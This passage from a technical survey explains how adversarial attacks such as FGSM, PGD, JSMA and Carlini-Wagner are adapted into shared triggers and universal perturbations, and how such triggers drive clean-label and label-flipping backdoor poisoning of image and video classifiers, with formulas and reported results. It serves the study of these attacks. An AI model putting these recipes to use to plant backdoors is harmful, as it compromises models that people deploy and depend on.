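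1. Share one variable. The attack optimizes a single $\delta$, or a single pattern and mask, instead of a new one for each picture.
2. Average a targeted loss over the generation set, or over a fresh minibatch at each step.
3. Keep the change small, either by projecting it back inside a limit after each step or by adding a penalty for its size to the loss.
4. Measure the ASR on inputs that played no part in the search.

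Projection suits an attacker who knows the permitted size beforehand and wants the highest ASR within it. A penalty suits someone who wants the smallest trigger that reaches a given ASR, which is usually the aim when scanning a model for backdoors. But the penalty needs a weight, and finding a good one can take many runs.

The search on a single picture ends when the label is $t$, but for a set the attacker has to decide what share of the pictures must be labelled $t$. Tao and colleagues, in their trigger-inversion study, used a threshold of 90% of the generation set for most methods. With a threshold below 100%, the search can leave out a few pictures that might otherwise require a much larger trigger.

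The computation per step grows with the number of pictures in the batch, so a step on 100 pictures takes roughly 100 times as much computation as a step on one. But the finished trigger can be applied to new pictures without further optimization.

### FGSM: average first, then take the sign

FGSM takes a single step, so the conversion takes one line:

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\nabla_x L(x,t)\Big)$$

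The order of the two operations matters. Suppose two pictures, each with only two values, have the targeted-loss gradients $g_1=(-3,\,1)$ and $g_2=(-1,\,-2)$. Attacked separately with a limit of $e$, the first picture gets the step $(+e,\,-e)$, which lowers its loss by $3e+e=4e$. The second gets $(+e,\,+e)$, which lowers its loss by $e+2e=3e$. All figures in this example are first-order approximations, which treat the gradients as constant over the step.

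A shared step uses the mean gradient, $(-2,\,-0.5)$. Both entries are negative, so the step is $(+e,\,+e)$. This is the same step the second picture would get on its own, and it lowers that picture's loss by $3e$. The first picture's loss falls by only $3e-e=2e$, because the second coordinate moves the wrong way for that picture.

Taking the signs first and then averaging them gives a different result. The signs are $(-1,\,+1)$ and $(-1,\,-1)$, which average to $(-1,\,0)$. The signs in the second coordinate cancel because taking signs discards the fact that the second gradient is twice as steep there. If the attack leaves that coordinate unchanged, the losses fall by $3e$ and $e$.

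| Step | First loss falls by | Second loss falls by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | $4e$ | $3e$ | $3.5e$ |
| Sign of the mean gradient | $2e$ | $3e$ | $2.5e$ |
| Mean of the signs | $3e$ | $e$ | $2e$ |

Of all shared steps within the limit, the one that moves each value by $\epsilon$ against the sign of the mean gradient reduces the average loss the most, to first order. The reduction is $\epsilon\|\bar g\|_1$, where $\bar g$ is the mean gradient and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This is at most the average reduction from giving each picture its own step, and the two are equal only if no value has gradients of opposite sign in different pictures.

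One picture with a steep gradient can also outweigh all the others. If its gradient is 100 at some coordinate and 99 other pictures have a gradient of $-1$ there, the mean is positive, and the shared step moves that coordinate the wrong way for 99 of the 100 pictures. The capped loss helps only if the loss on the steep picture is also above the cap.

A single FGSM step shared across all inputs is a weak way to make a trigger. Even when Carlini and Wagner computed the targeted step separately for each picture, it rarely made Inception v3 predict the target class, and a shared step can't be adapted to individual pictures.

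### PGD: the same step, many times

The converted PGD starts from a random $\delta$ inside the box and repeats these steps.

1. Draw a minibatch $B$ from the generation set.
2. Add $\delta$ to each picture in $B$ and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Average the gradients of the targeted loss over $B$.
4. Move $\delta$ by $-\alpha$ times the sign of that average.
5. Clip every value of $\delta$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

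In ordinary PGD, one projection enforces both the size limit and the valid range of brightness. Here they need separate steps, because the size limit applies to $\delta$ while the valid range applies to each picture. A white pixel cannot get any brighter, so the same $\delta$ may take full effect on one picture and have almost no effect on another.

Very small batches bring back the problem of averaged signs. With batches of one picture, the first picture in the example moves $\delta$ by $(+e,\,-e)$ and the second moves it by $(+e,\,+e)$. If the gradients do not change between the two steps, the second coordinate ends up where it began. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) reports that, in practice, gradients from small batches are unstable and each use of the sign loses information. Larger batches helped, but very large ones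 produced perturbations that generalized worse. The paper attributes this to "sharp" optima, where a small change in the pictures or the model can spoil the result. The batch size with the lowest loss on the generation set is therefore not necessarily the best one for a trigger.

### Adding and replacing

FGSM and PGD add a perturbation to the picture, whereas a sticker replaces the pixels it covers. For a single picture, this difference doesn't affect what an attack can do. If a pixel has the value 0.2, adding 0.3 gives the same result as replacing it with 0.5, and anyone who knows the original value can convert one into the other.

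Across a set of pictures, adding the same value to a pixel can give different results, while replacing the pixel with a fixed value gives the same result in every picture. Suppose the pixel is 0.2 in one picture and 0.9 in another. Adding 0.3 gives 0.5 in the first and, after clipping, 1.0 in the second. Replacing the pixel with 0.5 changes it by $+0.3$ in the first and $-0.4$ in the second.

Either can succeed where the other fails. If both pictures would move towards the target when the pixel gets brighter, adding 0.3 helps both, but replacing it with 0.5 darkens the second picture and hurts there. If the dark picture needs a brighter pixel and the bright picture a darker one, no single addition can help both, but a replacement value of 0.5 does. The first-order change in the loss makes this explicit, with $g_i(x)$ for the loss gradient at pixel $i$ of picture $x$ and $p_i$ for the replacement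 value:

$$\text{addition:}\;\; g_i(x)\,\delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{replacement:}\;\; g_i(x)\,(p_i - x_i)$$

The choice also determines which size limit makes sense. An added perturbation stays within $\epsilon$ on every picture, so addition fits an L-infinity limit. A replaced pixel can change by nearly the full range on some pictures, even if its new value looks moderate, so replacement is more naturally limited by the number of pixels replaced. Replacement also removes any evidence for the original class that those pixels contained.

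### JSMA: add up the derivatives before choosing a pair

JSMA was already a replacement attack, since it sets each chosen pixel to full brightness whatever its value was. Tao and colleagues name it among the attacks that people can adapt for triggers but do not say how. Following the original formulas, the natural way is to average the two quantities that JSMA computes for each pair of pixels:

$$\bar\alpha_{pq} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\alpha_{pq}(x), \qquad \bar\beta_{pq} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\beta_{pq}(x)$$

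As before, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the target's score rises when both pixels get brighter, and $\beta$ is the combined rate for all other classes. The attack chooses the pixel pair with the largest $-\bar\alpha_{pq}\,\bar\beta_{pq}$ among those with $\bar\alpha_{pq}>0$ and $\bar\beta_{pq}<0$, sets both pixels to white in every picture, removes them from the list, and recomputes the derivatives. It repeats these steps until the model classifies enough of the generation set as $t$ or the pixel budget runs out.

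As with FGSM, the attack has to average over the pictures first, before it multiplies $\alpha$ by $\beta$. Suppose a pair has $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=-3$ on one picture, and $\alpha=-3$ and $\beta=4$ on another. The pair is useful on the first picture and harmful on the second, but the product $-\alpha\beta$ is 12 on both, so an attack that averaged the products would rate the pair highly. An attack that averages first gets $\bar\alpha=\bar\beta=0.5$ and correctly rejects the pair, because $\bar\beta$ must be negative.

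The derivatives need one further correction when pixels are replaced rather than added to. A pixel that is already white cannot contribute anything, however large its derivative, so each derivative is multiplied by $1-x_i$, the pixel's distance from white. This correction matters more for a set of pictures than for one, because the same pixel can be black in half of them and white in the other half.

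The search over pairs takes the same time however many pictures the set contains, because the attack averages each pixel's derivatives first. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the attack searches 306,936 pairs. Computing the derivatives takes longer with more pictures, because the attack has to recompute them for every picture after changing each pair. As in the original attack, the search over pairs is impractical on large pictures.

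### Carlini-Wagner: penalize the size

The L2 attack converts directly if the attacker keeps to addition:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + \frac{c}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} f(x+\delta)$$

Here $f$ is the logit margin, which stops falling once the target's score leads by $\kappa$. This has an added advantage for a set of pictures, because any picture that the perturbation already sends to $t$ by that margin drops out of the gradient, and the search concentrates on the rest. The cap had the same effect in the untargeted attack.

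*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) used a loss of this kind early on, in both untargeted and targeted forms, with $\kappa=0$ and a penalty on the perturbation's norm. A separate network produced the perturbation, but the loss would be the same if an optimizer adjusted $\delta$ directly.

Researchers have adapted the L0 version of the attack, which repeatedly freezes pixels and reruns the optimization, for small triggers. Tao and colleagues describe the adaptation as optimizing a set of inputs instead of one, but the adapted attack also replaces pixels instead of adding to them. It applies the trigger with the mask formula for patches, where every entry of $m$ is now 0 or 1 and the pattern is $p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$. All pictures share $m$ and $w$. In the original attack, $w$ described the finished picture and $\delta$ was its difference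 from $x$, so sharing $w$ across pictures means sharing the finished pixels rather than the difference.

At the start, the mask allows every pixel to change, so the formula, taken literally, gives $x'=p$ for every input and nothing remains of the original pictures. In the first round, the attack therefore looks for a single picture that the network assigns to $t$, and the distance penalty pulls that picture towards the average of the generation set. Parts of the originals reappear only as the attack freezes pixels. If the formula added $p$ to each input instead, the originals would be present throughout, and the attack would have to find a change that works on all of them from the first round.

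The rule for freezing pixels needs care for the same reason. The original attack estimates a pixel's contribution from its gradient and its change, but when the trigger replaces pixel values, that change differs from picture to picture.

### Why a pattern can fit its pictures and fail on others

A colour pattern of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values. To first order, each picture in the generation set imposes one condition on them, that $g_i\cdot\delta$ be sufficiently negative. If there are fifty pictures with linearly independent gradients and no limit on the size of $\delta$, some pattern meets all fifty conditions, even if the pictures have nothing in common. The search can build such a pattern from fifty separate parts, each of which works on its own picture but doesn't help on a new one.

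A size limit makes this kind of memorizing harder as the set grows. Suppose that all the gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that every loss has to fall by $a$. The shortest perturbation that achieves this for $N$ pictures is

$$\delta = -a\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = a\sqrt{N}$$

Going from 50 pictures to 5,000 makes this solution ten times as long. If all the gradients pointed the same way, a perturbation of length $a$ would be enough for any number of pictures, including unseen ones. A large set and a tight limit therefore favour directions that the pictures share.

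Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found evidence of such directions. For many validation pictures, they computed the smallest change that altered the label, scaled each change to length 1, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions these changes had most in common. A relatively small number of directions accounted for much of the variation, which was not true of random vectors. A random vector drawn from the space spanned by the first 100 directions fooled nearly 38% of a separate set of pictures, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector of the same length. This explains how a modest sample can be enough, because the search covers a small space instead of one with 150,000 dimensions.

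Measurements of set size are consistent with this. A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per ImageNet class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of validation pictures. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) puts the number of pictures needed for a 50% fooling rate at around 2,000. Shafahi and colleagues found that their attack on Inception v3 improved significantly once the set contained more pictures than there were classes. They made more passes over the smaller sets (100 for 500 pictures, against 10 for the largest sets), so the weaker results are unlikely to be due to too few gradient steps.

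Those figures all come from untargeted attacks, and a trigger with a chosen target may need more pictures. In the trigger-inversion study by Tao and colleagues, the adapted Carlini-Wagner trigger for getting turtles classified as kangaroos worked on none of the unseen turtles. If it met the 90% threshold on its 50 pictures, as the procedure implies, it had overfitted to them. It replaced about 2,000 pixels, or some 6,000 colour values, with no limit on the size of each change. But 50 pictures are not always too few, since the group's own method reached 70% on the unseen turtles with a smaller trigger.

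Park and colleagues tested the effect of set size in another way. They added targeted perturbations to training pictures, labelled each picture with its perturbation's target, and trained a new network on the result. Since the targets were random, the perturbations were the only useful clue to the labels. The new network's accuracy on clean test pictures from ten classes therefore shows how much the perturbations had in common with real features of those classes. Accuracy was 74.5% when each perturbation was computed for a single picture and 57.4% when eight pictures shared one, but it fell to 34.3% for 16 and 21.8% for 32. These results suggest that a pattern computed from a handful of pictures still resembles an ordinary adversarial perturbation more than a universal one, although they don't measure ASR.

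Patterns computed from larger sets also look different. Park and colleagues recognized birds, dog heads and the outlines of cars in them, and the patches that looked most like the target class also had the highest ASR on their own. These perturbations kept part of their effect when the group shifted them across the picture, while those made for single pictures fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. A pattern that must work on many pictures cannot depend on lining up with the contents of any one of them, which is useful in a trigger.

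The variety of the pictures should matter too. If every turtle in the generation set is in blue water, the search may find a pattern that works only against blue. A universal trigger needs examples from all classes, while a label-specific trigger needs varied examples of its victim class. The evidence is thin and somewhat surprising. When Park and colleagues computed UAPs from a single class or subclass instead of a random mixture, the accuracy of their newly trained networks hardly changed, at 23.9% and 27.1% against 23.2%. But they didn't measure whether the narrower UAPs worked on pictures from other classes.

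The pictures may not even have to come from the dataset the network was trained on. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) compares UAPs that one method computed from ImageNet and from COCO, a different collection of photographs. On VGG16, the fooling rate was 94.3% with ImageNet and 92.2% with COCO. The difference was larger on ResNet-152, at 90.1% against 79.9%. The survey's explanation is that a UAP has its own features, which dominate the network's prediction, so the pictures it is added to act more like noise. If so, the generation set mainly has to supply enough varied noise. However, these are again fooling rates, and making the network predict a chosen class is a stricter test.

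The same difference in scoring affects claims about surrogate models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that a UAP computed on VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on more than half of the pictures. Park and colleagues counted only pictures that the network assigned to the target class, and found that UAPs transferred to other networks much less well than perturbations made for single pictures.

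## 2018 to 2021: adversarial perturbations as triggers in poisoned training

Poor transfer to other networks matters less to an attacker who can tamper with the training data, since poisoned training can teach a network to respond even to an arbitrary drawn pattern. Several groups still began to compute their triggers, expecting a network to learn a pattern more easily if it already pushed images towards the target class. Such a trigger might need fewer poisoned examples, or work even when too faint to see.

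### The argument for computing a trigger

Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, put the argument in terms of the boundary between two classes. Take a picture $x$ of class $c$, and let $M(x)$ be the amount by which the target's raw score exceeds the score of $c$:

$$M(x) = Z(x)_t - Z(x)_c$$

This is negative for a picture that the network classifies correctly. Suppose it is $-10$. A faint hand-drawn pattern may leave it near $-10$, so training has to make up the whole difference. A computed pattern of the same strength might raise it to $-4$, so training has to make up only the remaining 4. Liao and colleagues therefore required only that their trigger bring the pictures closer to the target class, even if it did not change any label by itself.

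The argument is a plausible hypothesis about learning, but the formula cannot prove it. Training changes the network's response to every pattern, and the network may learn a simple drawn pattern as quickly as an adversarial one.

### A faint pattern on traffic signs

To compute the trigger, Liao and colleagues ran a targeted form of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' loop on pictures from one source class $c$. They found each correction with a targeted version of DeepFool. With $w$ for the gradient of $M$ at the current picture, one DeepFool step is

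$$r = \frac{|M|}{\|w\|_2^2}\; w$$

To first order, this step raises $M$ by $w \cdot r = |M|$, which closes the gap. The paper's pseudocode shows only the fraction, but the step also needs the direction $w$. The loop stops after a fixed number of passes.

Their main experiments used pictures of German traffic signs, 32 by 32 pixels in 43 classes. The victim was a small convolutional network, and the surrogate model was a version of LeNet-5. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. They tested five pairs of source and target classes, including one with stop signs as the source and 110 km/h speed limits as the target. The poisoned pictures came from the source class and carried the target's label. For comparison, the group drew a trigger by hand, a regular grid that brightened one pixel in every block of four by 10.

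The table gives the average ASR in per cent when the attacker poisoned the data before training. In the "separate data" rows, the attacker had 23,520 pictures that the victim did not train on.

| Trigger and attacker's data | 4,000 poisoned | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed, separate data | 88.1 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Drawn grid, separate data | 22.0 | 48.0 | 54.5 | 50.9 |
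| Computed, victim's training data | 94.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Drawn grid, victim's training data | 72.1 | 62.9 | 93.2 | 88.2 |

The computed trigger reduced clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and the grid reduced it by up to one point. With separate data, 6,000 poisoned pictures made up 2.8% of the training set. The abstract's "around 1%" fits a second setting, in which the attacker poisons the data used to update an existing network. With six poisoned pictures per batch of 128, the ASR was 90.0%, and the group puts the injection rate at 1.4%. The group apparently got that rate by dividing 1,500 poisoned pictures by all the data set aside for the update. But it measured the ASR after only 250 batches, when nearly 5% of the pictures the network had processed were poisoned.

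The attacker's data may also not have been fully separate from the victim's. Liao and colleagues made five altered copies of every training picture before dividing up the data, so the attacker may have held copies of pictures that the victim trained on.

On these signs the computed trigger clearly did better, but the two triggers were equal only in L-infinity size. The grid changed a quarter of the pixels, while the computed pattern could change all of them, so its L2 size could be up to twice as large. In one comparison in the update setting, a computed pattern with a limit of 6 did about as well as the grid at 10. At those strengths, for an image with $n$ values, the grid has an L2 size of $5\sqrt{n}$ and the computed pattern has one of at most $6\sqrt{n}$. Part of the advantage may therefore come from spreading the change over more pixels, whatever its direction. A test with a random pattern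 of the same strength on every pixel would have separated the effect of spreading the change from the effect of its direction.

The advantage also disappeared on easier tasks. On MNIST, the grid reached nearly 100% with a change of 1 out of 255 and ten poisoned pictures, so the group did not try a computed trigger. On CIFAR-10, both triggers exceeded 98% for the one pair of classes the group tested. The computed trigger was also less robust to blurring the test pictures, which cut its ASR by 34.6% but hardly affected the grid's.

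### PGD used to make pictures harder

Because Liao and colleagues changed the labels of the poisoned pictures, anyone who looked through the training data could have found stop signs labelled as speed limits. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by putting the trigger only on pictures that belong to the target class. But the network can learn such pictures from their ordinary content and ignore the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) demonstrated this problem on CIFAR-10, using a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner as the trigger. Even when the pattern was on 1,250 pictures, a quarter of the target class, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

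Their solution uses PGD, though not to make a trigger. Before stamping the corner pattern on a picture, they changed the picture so that a separately trained network would find it hard to classify. The search for a computed trigger lowers the loss for $t$ with one $\delta$ shared by pictures from other classes. Here each picture $x$ already belongs to $t$ and gets its own $\delta_x$, which raises that loss:

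$$\max_{\delta_x}\; L(x+\delta_x,\,t)$$

The attacker needs these perturbations only for the training data. At test time, the attacker adds the same corner pattern as before, which is computed without gradients.

The perturbation weakens the evidence for the image's real class, so the corner pattern becomes the more reliable clue to the label. Turner and colleagues limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 300 for pixel values from 0 to 255, or about 1.2 for values from 0 to 1. All the images they inspected at this limit still looked correctly labelled. With 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Clean accuracy was 92% with random crops and flips during training and 87% without them, and the attack had no apparent effect on either figure.

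They also checked the explanation directly by tracking the loss on poisoned images during training. The loss was as low as on clean images, or lower, when the corner pattern was present, but it stayed high on the same images without the pattern. The network was therefore recognizing them mainly by the pattern.

Adding a little random noise to make the pictures harder to classify strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network trained on pictures with no clear content learns to follow the pattern only when nothing contradicts it, and in a test picture the real object does. A PGD perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to follow the pattern despite opposing evidence.

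This account of learning is awkward for the argument in favour of computed triggers. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the target's raw score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_t} = F(x)_t - 1$$

If the network gives a poisoned picture a probability of 0.1 for class $t$, the gradient is $-0.9$. At a probability of 0.99 it is only $-0.01$. Poisoned pictures with a low probability for $t$ therefore affect training most, and a trigger that pushes pictures towards $t$ weakens their effect. This may not matter much when the attacker changes the labels, since a faint pattern still leaves pictures of another class far from $t$. It matters more when the labels are correct, because the pictures already belong to $t$ and the trigger adds further evidence for it.

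### A patch for videos

Zhao, Ma and colleagues used both techniques together in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020). They first tested Turner and colleagues' method on harder data, always poisoning 30% of the target class. Its ASR was 78.2% on CIFAR-10, 43.7% on CIFAR-100 (which has more classes and fewer images per class), and 25.2% on ten classes of larger photographs. On UCF-101, a video dataset covering 101 human actions, it was 1.1%, about the same as random guessing.

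A computed patch replaced the drawn trigger. The surrogate network was trained on the clean videos and had the architecture the attacker expected the victim to use.

The search is the shared version of PGD, except that it replaces pixels instead of adding to them and limits only the area of the change. The patch is a 20 by 20 pixel square in the bottom right corner of a 224 by 224 frame, or 0.8% of the picture, and it can look different in every frame. The search starts from random values and takes 2,000 signed steps of size 1, each computed from ten random videos of classes other than $t$.

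Zhao and colleagues then perturbed videos from the target class using PGD with a limit of 16/255 before adding the patch. One version raised the loss for the video's own class, as Turner and colleagues had done. The other pushed the network's output towards equal probabilities for all classes. The next table gives the ASR in per cent on UCF-101 for I3D, a network that processes 64 frames together. In every case the group poisoned about 30 videos of people applying eye make-up, or 30% of that class and 0.3% of the dataset.

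| Trigger | No PGD on the videos | PGD away from own class | PGD towards equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed drawn pattern | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random pattern | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Computed patch | 61.1 | 82.2 | 76.9 |

The combination of drawn pattern and PGD away from the video's own class seems to match the earlier method, so the 0.0% here and the 1.1% above may be two runs of one experiment. On HMDB-51, a second set of videos, the computed patch reached 69.2% without PGD and about 81% with it, while no other trigger exceeded 4.1%. The result also held across ten target classes of UCF-101, where the ASR of the computed patch ranged from 70.2% to 91.3% and the earlier method never exceeded 3.8%. A patch of 28 by 28 pixels raised the ASR for the make-up class to 93.7%.

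The clean I3D network classified 91.5% of UCF-101 test videos correctly. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy did not obviously decline after poisoning and in some cases rose slightly, but they give no figures.

The ASR stayed above 60% when Zhao and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 70% of the target class, but fell to almost zero when they poisoned all of it. Turner and colleagues had seen nearly the opposite failure. When they poisoned every picture in a class, the network relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified clean pictures of that class. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a network with no clean examples of the class never learns the features that the computed patch imitates, and relies on more conspicuous ones instead. One candidate is the PGD perturbation itself, which would then be present in every training video of the class but in no test video.

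### AdvDoor: a targeted UAP as the trigger

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDoor*, returned to a perturbation that covers the whole picture, using a targeted UAP as the trigger, and report an ASR of around 98%. As Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) describe the procedure in *Silent Killer*, the attacker uses a surrogate model to compute a UAP that moves pictures from a source class to the target class, then adds it to training pictures from the source class and changes their labels to $t$. On CIFAR-10 this gave an ASR of 96% to 100% without reducing accuracy on clean pictures.

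The recipe closely resembles that of Liao and colleagues, who mainly wanted a trigger that people would not notice. Zhang and colleagues used theirs mainly to hide the backdoor from automatic detectors. They report that detectors missed their poisoned models and pictures much more often than those with ordinary patches. Zhao and colleagues make a similar claim for some detectors, though another detector found most of their poisoned videos.

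AdvDoor's 98% is not directly comparable with the 82.2% for videos, because its trigger is label-specific, while the video patch had to work on 100 classes with correctly labelled poisoned data. Correct labels alone make a large difference. When Lederer and colleagues put targeted UAPs on correctly labelled MNIST digits, the average ASR was 78.7%, and only 24.7% for turning a 3 into a 1. Like Turner and colleagues, they suspect the trigger fails when the network can easily learn the digits themselves.

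### What the trigger does to a clean model

An ASR measured after poisoning combines what the trigger could already do with what training added. The second part is

$$G(\delta) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}}(\delta) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(\delta)$$

If computed triggers are easier to learn, $G$ should be larger for a computed trigger than for a drawn one of the same size. A full test therefore takes four measurements, because each trigger has to be measured on both a clean network and a poisoned one.

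Liao and colleagues made three of them. At the strength they used for poisoning, their computed trigger had an ASR of 1.6% on a clean network. Poisoning with 6,000 pictures and separate data raised this by about 89 percentage points. They did not measure the grid on a clean network, but its final ASR was 48%, so it gained at most 48 points. This supports the hypothesis for traffic signs, subject to the doubt about L2 size.

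In the same test, the ASR on the clean network rose to 28.4% when Liao and colleagues raised the limit to 20, 74.7% at 30 and 90.8% at 40. An attacker who didn't mind a visible perturbation could thus have reached the same ASR without poisoning the training data, but poisoning allowed a trigger a quarter as strong. Liao and colleagues do not specify whether the clean network was the surrogate or had the victim's architecture. If it was the surrogate, the trigger would probably have been even less effective against a clean version of the victim.

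For the video patch, Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this control, and there are reasons to think the patch might have worked on a clean network. Its colours had no limit, and the surrogate had the victim's architecture and training data. It also reached 61.1% when the poisoned videos were correctly labelled and otherwise unchanged, a setting in which a network has little reason to learn a trigger. In another test it reached 68.1% with a tiny amount of poison. (The paper prints "0.001%" of the dataset, which would be a tenth of one video. A rate of 0.1%, or about ten videos, is more likely.)

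To reach an ASR of 82.2%, poisoning added 77 points if the patch had an ASR of 5% on a clean network, but only 12 if it had 70%. In either case, the computed patch was much more useful to the attacker than the drawn triggers, but this comparison cannot show that the network learned it more easily. The collapse at 100% poisoning makes the result harder to interpret, because it means that at least one kind of training removed whatever effect the patch had on a clean network.

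The same question applies to AdvDoor's 98% ASR. A targeted UAP by definition works on a clean network, so measuring what poisoning added requires comparing that figure with the ASR of the same UAP on a clean copy of the victim. The question hardly arises for the corner pattern of Turner and colleagues, because nobody optimized it to have any effect. It had little effect even after they trained a network with the pattern on a small number of otherwise unaltered images.

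Some later studies did include the control. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), PGD perturbations computed separately for each picture had an ASR of 41% to 76% on a clean network, depending on the surrogate, and 82% to 97% after poisoning 1% of the data. In each case, the perturbations achieved at least half of the final ASR without any poisoning.

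## 2019 to 2023: choosing which pixels a trigger may change

Liao and colleagues let their trigger spread over the whole traffic sign, and Zhao and colleagues fixed theirs to a square in one corner, so neither group had to search for the trigger's location. The search is harder when a trigger may occupy any 100 pixels of a picture, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels and there are more than $10^{140}$ ways to choose 100 of them.

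All the methods use gradients to score pixels. JSMA uses the scores only to add pixels to the trigger, while Carlini-Wagner uses them only to remove pixels. Three later methods can remove a pixel and later add it back.

### Adding pixels in pairs

JSMA's pair scores, $\alpha$ for the target class and $\beta$ for all others together, look expensive to compute, since the Jacobian has a row for every class. But they need only the sum over the other classes. For each pixel $i$, let

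$$a_i = \frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_j Z(x)_j \;-\; a_i$$

Then $\alpha_{pq} = a_p + a_q$ and $\beta_{pq} = b_p + b_q$. One backward pass through a network returns the gradient of a single number with respect to every pixel, so each picture needs only two passes, one for the target's logit and one for the sum of all logits, however many classes the network has. For a trigger, the attacker averages $a$ and $b$ over the generation set before searching for the best pair.

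The search for that pair takes up most of the computation as pictures grow. A picture with $n$ pixels has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 523,776 for 32 by 32 pixels and about 1.26 billion for 224 by 224. The larger picture has 49 times as many pixels but about 2,400 times as many pairs. Carlini and Wagner's figure of $2^{36}$ operations for ImageNet is higher still because they used larger pictures, treated the three colour values of a pixel separately and counted each pair in both orders.

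On small pictures, computing the gradients can take longer than the search. The gradients require passing 100 pictures through a network again for each pair of pixels the attacker chooses, which is far more work than the search's half a million sums and products.

Scoring single pixels instead of pairs is faster, but when Carlini and Wagner tried it on ImageNet, JSMA's success fell so sharply that they recorded the attack as always failing. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) also reports better results with pairs, although each step took longer.

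The formula allows another shortcut that still finds the best pair. If two other pixels each have a higher $a$ and a lower $b$ than pixel $p$, then $p$ cannot belong to the best pair. At least one of the two is not already $p$'s partner, and replacing $p$ with that pixel would raise the score. The search can therefore skip every such $p$ and form pairs only from the remaining pixels. How many remain depends on the pictures and the network.

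Combey and colleagues reduced the number of steps by improving the score. They started from the derivative of the target's log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log F(x)_t}{\partial x_i} = \big(1-F(x)_t\big)\frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{j \neq t} F(x)_j\,\frac{\partial Z(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

"Weighted" JSMA weights each competing class in $b$ by its probability, so a class that is very unlikely to be predicted hardly affects the choice of pixels. This removes the flaw that Carlini and Wagner had criticized. "Taylor" JSMA also multiplies each derivative by $1-x_i$, the pixel's distance from white. Both still need only two backward passes per picture, since the probabilities are fixed within a step.

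On 9,949 MNIST test digits, with a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, attacks succeeded 87.3% of the time with the original score, 97.0% with the weighted score and 98.7% with the Taylor score. Successful attacks changed an average of 44.6, 38.1 and 35.5 pixels, respectively. Attacking 1,000 digits one at a time took 3,964 seconds with the original score and 2,797 with the Taylor score. Attacking all 1,000 together took about 250 seconds with any of the three scores. Each attack was made for a single picture, so the results show that the better scores save steps, but not that they produce better triggers.

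### Removing the pixels that matter least

The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack repeatedly freezes the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change. For a trigger that replaces pixels, that product differs from picture to picture, so the natural score is its average:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} g_i(x)\,(p_i - x_i)$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the gradient of the penalty $f$ with respect to pixel $i$ of the triggered image, and $p_i$ is the trigger's value at that pixel. The attack removes the pixel with the smallest $|s_i|$, then optimizes the others again.

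Tao and colleagues describe a slightly different rule for their adapted attack. They score each pixel by multiplying the gradient by the trigger's value, on a scale from $-0.5$ to 0.5, and remove every pixel whose score falls below a threshold. A mid-grey trigger pixel has the value 0 on this scale, so its score is 0 even if it covers a white pixel and the label depends on it. If their program follows the formula as written, it may discard useful pixels because of their colour.

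Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, used removal to make triggers for poisoned training, but their search does not involve any pictures. They chose one neuron in the last hidden layer, the one with the largest weight in the target's raw score, and looked for a pattern that activates it strongly when the network receives the pattern alone. With $A(u)$ for the neuron's output on pattern $u$, and $u^0$ for the random noise at the start, the search lowers

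$$f(u) = 10\,A(u^0) - A(u)$$

It then proceeds as follows.

1. Set the mask to 1 for every pixel, which allows all of them to change.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that lower $f$, changing only the allowed pixels.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of $f$ at the result and the change $\delta$ of each pixel. Set the mask to 0 at the pixel with the smallest product:

$$j^* = \arg\min_j\; \delta_j\, g_j, \qquad m_{j^*} = 0$$

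4. Continue from the pattern just found until only the chosen number of pixels remains.

The paper defines $\delta$ as a gradient in one sentence but as the change in the pattern in the pseudocode. The second definition fits the paper's explanation of the product. The formula lacks an absolute value, an error also found in Carlini and Wagner's paper.

Carlini and Wagner's attack resets a frozen pixel to its original value, but this pseudocode keeps it at its current value. The final trigger presumably leaves out the frozen pixels, so it would differ from the pattern that the search optimized.

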